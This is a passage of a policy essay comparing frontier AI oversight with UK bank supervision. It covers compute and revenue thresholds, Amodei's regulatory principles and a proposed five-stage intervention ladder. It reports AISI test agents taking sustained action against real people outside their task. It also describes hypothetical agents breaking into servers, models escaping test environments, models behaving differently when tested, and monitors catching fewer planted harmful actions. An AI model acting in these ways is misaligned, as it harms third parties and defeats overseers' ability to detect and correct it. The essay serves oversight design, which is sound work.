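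Companies are also spending more on training, so more models cross a fixed threshold every year, including some well behind the best ones. If regulators raised the threshold to exclude these models, they would miss even more of the cheap and capable ones. If they lowered it to include Pinmill, they would also bring in many developers whose models pose little danger.

California's yearly review is meant to keep the law focused on models at the frontier of AI development. This suits a law about the newest risks, but if Pinmill's model can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so after Larkfield releases a much stronger one. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation.

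The revenue threshold also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not face the strictest duties until 2028. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but no revenue would not face them at all, however powerful its model. New York's original spending test would have been more likely to cover such a company.

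### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

A developer can plan around a fixed threshold. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's reviewers to consider whether a company can tell, before training a model, that the law will apply to it. They must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. Revenue meets these criteria well. A company also usually knows roughly how much computation it plans to buy, but it would find it harder to predict how an official will judge a model that does not exist yet.

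A threshold also gives officials less room to make exceptions for companies they like. But developers can still influence whether they exceed it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that they could leave out much of their computation if the rules covered only the final training run. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on versions it discards and 7 × 10^25 on the version it releases. Its total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above the states' threshold, but the released version alone is below it. The state laws explicitly count the original training run and later changes to the model, but they do not mention discarded versions.

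The four thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses while answering questions, even though developers can often get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer. Caputo argued in 2025 that the older method of improving models, mainly by using more computation in the first stage of training, was coming to an end. That may have been premature, but compute thresholds become less informative whenever developers find other ways to improve their models.

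Expert reviewers could consider all of this. They could test Pinmill's model, see who uses it and decide that it needs close oversight. But people who can do this work would be hard to find. The PRA's supervisors have long experience of banks and receive regular data in a standard format, yet they still sometimes misjudge a bank. An AI regulator would probably have to compete with developers for staff and rely on them for much of its information.

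Reviewers would also face lobbying. Larkfield could send lawyers and scientists to argue that its model is safer than the tests suggest, while Pinmill could afford neither. It would help to adopt the PRA's rule that firms should not treat supervision as a negotiation, and to have people outside the review team check its conclusions. Fixed numbers do not remove this pressure, because companies can lobby the legislators who choose them. New York changed its test before any developer had to comply with it.

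The federal government provides an example of judgement without a published standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking model releases based on "unspecified criteria". A developer in that position cannot tell what would bring closer scrutiny or whether officials treat its rivals the same way. The PRA also relies on judgement, but it publishes the definitions of its categories.

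A sensible compromise would be to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who must notify the regulator, and expert review to decide who gets the closest oversight. Many developers would have to send a short form, but only a few would face expensive duties. The regulator would also need the power to investigate a model below the threshold, and should give written reasons whenever it moves a developer to a higher or lower level of oversight. The EU already has much of this system, but a developer above its threshold faces the full duties unless the Commission accepts its objections.

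### Regulating the company or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, instead of to particular models or the ways people use them. Ball later joined the White House science office.

Bank supervision offers some support for applying rules to AI companies rather than to individual models. The PRA gives an impact category to a bank rather than to each of its mortgages, because the same managers and controls affect everything the bank does. Similarly, a developer's security team protects all its models, including unreleased ones. If Larkfield used an unreleased model to run its own research, a rule about released products would miss the risk, but a rule about the company could cover it. A company rule would also make it harder to avoid oversight by dividing the work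 among models that each stay below the threshold.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use a model's training compute to determine whether a developer is covered, and the company's revenue to determine how much it has to do. The EU's strictest duties depend on the model, so a small company can face them too.

Pinmill is the obvious problem for a law that covers only large developers. Supporters could reply that the most dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the richest companies, so overseeing those companies gives governments time to prepare. This is plausible, but that time will be short if training costs fall quickly. A law that judged size by revenue alone could also be too broad, since a supermarket chain with a small AI laboratory would count as a large developer.

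Other critics would regulate how people use AI, regardless of who built the model. A hospital that relies on an AI system for diagnosis should have to check that it works, and the developer's size makes little difference to the patient. But rules for hospitals would do nothing about a criminal who steals a model or uses it to design a weapon. Rules on use and rules on developers address different harms, and a government could reasonably have both.

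### Many small firms on one model

Small companies that build their products on the same AI model share an exposure, like the groups of small banks that worry the Prudential Regulation Authority.

Suppose 120 software companies each run the ordering systems of 0.5% of a country's pharmacies. Each would be minor by any of the tests above. If all of them use the same model and an update makes it misread doses, 60% of pharmacies could have the same problem on the same morning. Patients could not easily go elsewhere, because most nearby pharmacies would be affected too.

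If the shared model belongs to Larkfield, its developer is already under close oversight. It would be more dangerous if the companies had all downloaded a free model from Pinmill, which the state laws do not cover. The software companies would probably not be covered either, even if they had adapted a much larger model. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, and adapting a model usually takes far less than training one.

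The regulator should therefore score the shared model by the combined importance of everyone who depends on it, instead of scoring the 120 companies separately. The EU can partly account for this because the number of business users is one of its criteria for designating a model. A developer can count the business users of a model that runs on its own computers. For a model that anyone can download, there may be no such count, so a regulator would have to ask pharmacies, hospitals and other essential services which models their suppliers use.

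## Deciding when oversight of an AI developer should step up

Compute and revenue thresholds help governments decide which AI developers to watch, but they do not show whether a developer is becoming more dangerous. Under the state laws, Larkfield, the large fictional developer from the previous section, would have the same duties in a year when its safeguards worked well as in a year when they were breaking down. A bank supervisor would use the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) to distinguish between two such years at a bank. An AI regulator would need its own scale, and would first have to decide what to measure.

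### What counts as failure

A bank fails when it can no longer operate or meet the Threshold Conditions, so the PIF measures viability. An AI developer's viability is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Larkfield could be highly profitable when thieves copy its best model, or when a customer uses the model to shut down a power grid. Another developer could go bankrupt, delete its models and harm only its investors, staff and customers.

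A developer's failure is better defined as the point at which its safety controls can no longer prevent its models from causing grave harm. These controls include safeguards against misuse, security against theft, and the training and monitoring that stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. The developer's stage would show how close it is to that point.

A developer's finances would still matter as a cause of risk, because a developer that is running out of cash might cut its security team or rush out a model to please investors. The regulator could treat a cash shortage as a warning sign, much as the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) treats a weak business model.

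The regulator would have to judge the controls against what the models can do. If Marlingford, the invented bank, had doubled its risk-weighted assets at stage 1 without raising capital, its capital ratio would have fallen from 16% to 8%, below its minimum, even without any losses. Similarly, a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may be adequate for a model that can provide only textbook information, but inadequate for one that can guide an amateur through making a virus.

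The two scales are harder to keep apart for AI developers than for banks, because a new model ability increases a developer's potential impact and can also make its existing controls inadequate. The regulator could still assess separately how much harm the models could do if the controls failed and how likely the controls are to fail. A developer with very dangerous models and excellent controls would have high potential impact but be at stage 1, like a healthy bank in the highest of the PRA's four impact categories.

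### Borrowing from bank supervision

Other writers have looked to banking for ideas about AI oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study in 2024 on what AI regulation could learn from other regulated sectors. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills draws on the history of bank supervision to argue that government staff should have wide powers to collect information from developers and discretion over how to respond to it.

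In Wills's scheme, the law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would get regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

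These measures get steadily tougher, but Wills does not group them into stages or specify what evidence would justify moving from one to the next. His article does not mention the PIF, and none of the AI laws in the previous section contains anything like it. He prefers discretion partly because many of the worst risks are still speculative and rigid rules could soon be out of date. But he accepts that discretion can produce arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Published stages would ease both problems while reducing flexibility only a little, since the PRA's supervisors have them and still choose which measures to use.

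The longer paper behind the article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervisors often use their power effectively even where few people hold them to account. The British record is more mixed, since the FSA's supervisors had plenty of discretion over Northern Rock and the Co-operative Bank but escalated too late in both cases.

### The partial ladders that exist

Developers' own safety frameworks contain capability thresholds. A company might decide in advance to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon. Anthropic published an early framework of this kind in 2023, with numbered safety levels. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a version for the whole industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposal would limit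 how far AI could surpass people and require developers to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

A capability threshold can take effect before anyone is harmed, but it is not triggered when controls weaken and abilities stay the same. Larkfield might reach a threshold in January, add the promised safeguards, and lose half its security staff in June without crossing another one. The company also does much of the testing. California's law gives the thresholds some legal force by requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer still chooses them.

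The duty to report incidents, by contrast, applies only once something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. These reports, and the audits that Illinois will require, give officials information. But none of the three laws puts a developer under closer oversight because of a bad report, so a developer with three serious incidents in a month would have the same standing duties as one with none.

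A better example comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government. It gave AI agents internet access to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It committed to tightening limits on internet access, monitoring tests live, and reviewing how it designs them before restarting. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most testing.

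AISI responded to a specific event with a restriction that fitted the problem, and announced in advance the conditions for lifting it. Few of the other arrangements include conditions for stepping down. But AISI set these conditions itself and decided when it had met them, so its pause has the same weakness as a company's framework.

### Dario Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written the most detailed recent plan from a developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

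*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what each principle would involve. British bank supervision has only approximate equivalents.

| Amodei's principle | What it would require | Closest equivalent for a UK bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regulatory returns |
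| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use | Inspections, skilled person reports and formal powers |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees | A permanent supervision team |
| A speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help to build later ones | None |
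| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how quickly abilities advance across the industry | Loosely, the Financial Policy Committee's watch over the whole system |

VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement.

Most of these duties would apply to every frontier developer all the time, like the PRA's ordinary supervision of a stage 1 bank. The power to block training or a release is closer to a stage 4 measure. As Stanton describes them, the principles include little in between for a developer whose monitoring is getting worse but whose next model is still months away. A regulator that can only require reports or impose a ban may hesitate to impose the ban until it is too late.

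Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Published stages would be part of such a process. He has a direct interest in this, because the government had ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models a few months earlier, but his argument is still sound.

Anthropic has adopted some of the plan voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later ones. It also moved the start of its next training run from November to January, to strengthen its security and its work on making models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also warned against relying on companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that refuses to take part can put everyone at risk.

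Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports the plan's positions that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that a company that complies with regulation should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. However, he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a regulator should not define stage 1 by what the most careful developer currently does. The Co-operative Bank looked normal beside its rivals on the FSA's usual figures but was still short of capital.

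The leading companies agree more about testing than about who should act on the results. By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about the federal government's role. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and by early December Congress had passed no new law.

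### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already escalated oversight of an AI developer once without published stages. On 12 June 2026, it used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

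In PIF terms, Anthropic went from something like ordinary supervision to a stage 4 measure in a day, and back 18 days later. Speed alone does not make the order wrong, since Silicon Valley Bank UK entered resolution almost as suddenly. But outsiders could look up what powers the Bank of England had and when it could use them. Other AI developers had no published scale they could use to find out what evidence would lead to a similar order, or what they would have to do to get one lifted.

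A few days before the withdrawal, President Trump had issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of one model at the government's request.

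In October the government still had not published the framework. Conner could not find out which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had sued to enforce its request for information.

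Two early commentaries disagreed about the executive order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised it for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rule-making. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had created the basis for a workable system but had failed to make that system compulsory. The withdrawal gave both some support, because the government showed it could act forcefully but used a power from export law instead of the framework.

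The PRA publishes the stages of its framework and keeps private only which stage each bank is in. In the American case, the public learned which company the government had acted against but could not read the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to pass the exact test questions if officials published them, and a list of a developer's weak points would help thieves. These reasons do not justify hiding the stages, the powers available at each stage or the way to appeal.

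The case for keeping a developer's stage from the public is also weaker than it is for a bank. Depositors who leave a weak bank can make it fail, but if customers leave a developer because they hear that its controls are poor, fewer people use the risky model. The best reason for keeping the stage secret is that the news might attract attackers before the developer has fixed the problem. Either way, the developer's own directors should know its stage, because they have to fix the problem.

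### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an original illustration, and no government has adopted it. It applies the logic of the PIF to safety controls and assumes that lawmakers have given an authority the necessary powers.

| Stage | Evidence | The developer's duties | The authority's preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls adequate | Outside tests find that the controls suit the abilities of all the developer's models, including unreleased ones | Report regularly, give evaluators access, and keep a tested plan for withdrawing any model | Find out which essential services depend on the models |
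| 2. Weakness in controls | Monitors miss more test cases, security repairs are late, or evaluators can no longer see enough to judge | Fix the weakness by a deadline, report more often and pay for an outside review | Ask essential services for fallback plans, and collect the technical details needed to contain a model |
| 3. Controls inadequate unless the developer changes course | Abilities have outgrown the controls, or will do so before the next review | Stop specified uses, delay releases, restrict access and, if necessary, replace managers | Draft legal orders, rehearse a withdrawal and brief cyber-defence and health agencies in confidence |
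| 4. Grave failure imminent | Testers can reliably defeat the controls, or the developer cannot explain a serious incident | Pause the affected training, withdraw the model to a timetable and preserve all records | Confirm that substitutes work, place staff with the developer and prepare public warnings |
| 5. Control lost | Thieves have the model, it is acting beyond the developer's control, or grave harm has begun | Shut down every copy it can reach and help investigators | Contain the remaining copies, warn the public and help victims |

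The authority would decide most moves between stages by judgement, but a few fixed triggers would be useful as backstops. A confirmed theft of a dangerous model could automatically move the developer to stage 5. A model's unexplained escape from a test environment could put the developer at stage 4 or higher until someone finds the cause. The burden of proof could also shift from the authority, which would have to show that a control was weak at stages 1 and 2, to the developer, which would have to show that a restricted activity was safe from stage 3 onwards.

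Suppose Larkfield uses monitors, some of them other AI models, to check what its AI agents do. Each month, outside evaluators secretly plant 200 harmful actions among the agents' work and count how many the monitors catch. In January the monitors catch 190, or 95%, and Larkfield is at stage 1. After a new model arrives in March, they catch only 170, so the authority moves Larkfield to stage 2 and gives it two months to improve.

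By May the monitors catch 130. Larkfield is about to let thousands of copies of the model work on its research. If the copies attempted 20 seriously harmful actions a month, the monitors would miss an average of seven at their May success rate, compared with one at their January rate. The authority moves Larkfield to stage 3, forbids it from using the model for research and delays the model's wider release. Larkfield's managers promise a better monitor within three weeks. The authority should not count this promise until the monitor works, as with a bank's plan to raise capital.

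In June, an agent doing routine work for one of a small group of early customers breaks into another company's server. Larkfield cannot explain why, or rule out that other agents are doing the same. At stage 4, Larkfield withdraws the model, and the customers switch to an older one it has kept ready. To return to a lower stage, Larkfield would need more than a month without incidents. It would have to find the cause of the break-in, and its monitors would have to catch at least 190 actions in several tests in a row, using cases Larkfield had never seen. The FSA took the Co-operative Bank off its Watchlist without evidence of this kind.

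### Evidence weaker than a capital ratio

The Larkfield example is simpler than reality in one respect, because no real measure of safety controls is as well established as a capital ratio. Banks can make their ratios look better than they should, but they have calculated them by common rules for decades. Developers and governments have not agreed on one measure of how safe a model is.

The evidence is also getting harder to collect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A system is monitorable if monitors can catch it when it does something wrong. Monitors often read the system's actions and the reasoning it writes down, so they learn less from a model that can solve a problem without writing much. The paper behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*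 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

A developer's record could therefore improve because its monitors were missing more misbehaviour. To account for this, the illustrative ladder treats a loss of visibility as a reason to move a developer to stage 2, even if nobody has found any misbehaviour. Similarly, a bank can breach the Threshold Conditions by being too complex to supervise.

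Even honest tests with good visibility provide weaker evidence than they seem to. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test tasks without misbehaving. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks. Larkfield has 150 million users, and if each gave the model one task a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 15,000 cases of misbehaviour a day. More tests would not help much if the model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested.

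This is a reason to use several kinds of evidence, as the PRA does, and to record how confident the supervisors are. A stage 2 rating calls for repairs if it rests on a firm finding of bad security, but for more investigation if it was given because of uncertainty.

### Faster than the review cycle

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely quickly since about the summer. If the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A yearly review would then mostly cover models the developer had already replaced, and the two-year cycle the PRA is adopting for banks would be far too slow.

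Tying reviews to events would be better. Amodei's first principle does this by requiring one assessment when training starts and another when the company begins to use the model internally. The second assessment is important because an unreleased model can already be stolen, or do harm while it works on the company's research.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also give supervisors time to act on what they learn. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 during the wait, so an assessment from the first week would be dated by the end but still useful. Anthropic's 14-day period delays the company less, but leaves outside evaluators little time to test a model, argue with the developer about the results and repeat the tests after a fix.

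Continuous supervision would be affordable because few companies work at the frontier. If five companies each had a team of 20 supervisors, roughly the number who supervise HSBC, the authority would need 100 specialists, or about 7% of the PRA's budgeted staff. Hiring them would be harder than paying for the posts, since developers can offer far higher salaries. Wills suggests that governments could compete by offering real authority and the chance to serve the public.

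### Nobody can resolve an AI developer

The comparison with banking is weakest at the highest stage of intervention, because no authority has powers and funds to deal with a failing AI developer like those the Bank of England and the FSCS have for a failing bank.

Lawmakers could create some of them by letting an administrator take over Larkfield's computers, keep an older and safer model running for hospitals and other essential customers, and lock away the dangerous one. The administrator could also sell the business to a developer with better controls, although there might be only two or three plausible buyers and each sale would leave the industry more concentrated. Larkfield would have to prepare for this while healthy, as British banks prepare for a solvent exit. Its preparations would include keeping the older model working and recording how to run it without the usual staff.

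None of this would help an administrator recover copies of a model that thieves have taken or that Pinmill, the small invented developer, has let anyone download. Money also cannot repair the worst harms, such as an epidemic, whereas the FSCS can repay most depositors of a failed bank in full.

The authority should therefore act earlier on this ladder than the PRA does on its own ladder, and accept more false alarms. But if a false alarm led to a model's withdrawal, a hospital that had built its work around the model could be in difficulty within hours, and some patients might be worse off than if it had stayed in use. Fallback plans at stage 2 reduce this harm, which makes it easier for the authority to act in time.

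### Would the ladder protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it covers. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He had earlier told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that developers were responsible for safety and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

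Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for small developers. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, Larkfield would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it and Pinmill about 17%. The PRA avoids much of this problem by supervising small firms lightly. An AI authority could do the same by applying the full ladder of intervention stages only to developers with high potential impact, which would exclude a company that adapts a model to sort invoices.

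But Pinmill's model is nearly as good at cyberattacks as Larkfield's, so oversight would have to cover it too. VandeHei and Allen note that advocates of AI safety have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. The authority could pay to test such models and recover the money through fees based on revenue. If testing both developers cost $10 million a year, Pinmill would pay about $50,000 and Larkfield the rest. Pinmill would still need to spend staff time on supervision and fix any problems the testers found.

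Some people who want regulation also worry that the regulated companies will capture it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. VandeHei and Allen suggest that perhaps people should believe the companies when they ask for limits. A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it, so lawmakers have to judge each rule on its merits.

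Capture can also happen slowly after a law has passed. Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential, particularly when the companies know more and pay better. An AI authority could rotate its managers and have outsiders check their conclusions, as the PRA does. It could also publish, after a delay, how many developers had been at each stage. Parliament or Congress could then ask why, for example, every developer had stayed at stage 1 through a year of serious incidents.

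### Is the developer the right place to look?

Another objection is that AI's effects on society may depend less on what models can do than on how fast people and organisations change. If so, the best defence may be a more resilient society, and a ladder could draw attention and money towards a few developers and away from the hospitals, banks and power companies that need to become harder to damage.

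Unlike a ladder, resilience works whichever model an attacker uses. A power company that repairs its old software is better protected from Larkfield's model, Pinmill's and models no regulator knows about. If a government had money for only one approach and expected dangerous abilities to spread quickly to small developers, it would have good reason to choose resilience.

However, slow change in society gives less protection against someone who steals a model, or against a model that its developer cannot control. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, while a criminal can use a stolen one the same day. Larkfield can also put an unreleased model to work on its own research long before most businesses have heard of it. In these cases the developer's controls are the first defence, and may be the only one available in time.

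The two approaches also need some of the same work. To prepare for a withdrawal, the authority has to find out which pharmacies depend on Larkfield's model and whether they can manage without it. The resulting fallback plans would be just as useful if the model failed because of a faulty update or a data centre fire.
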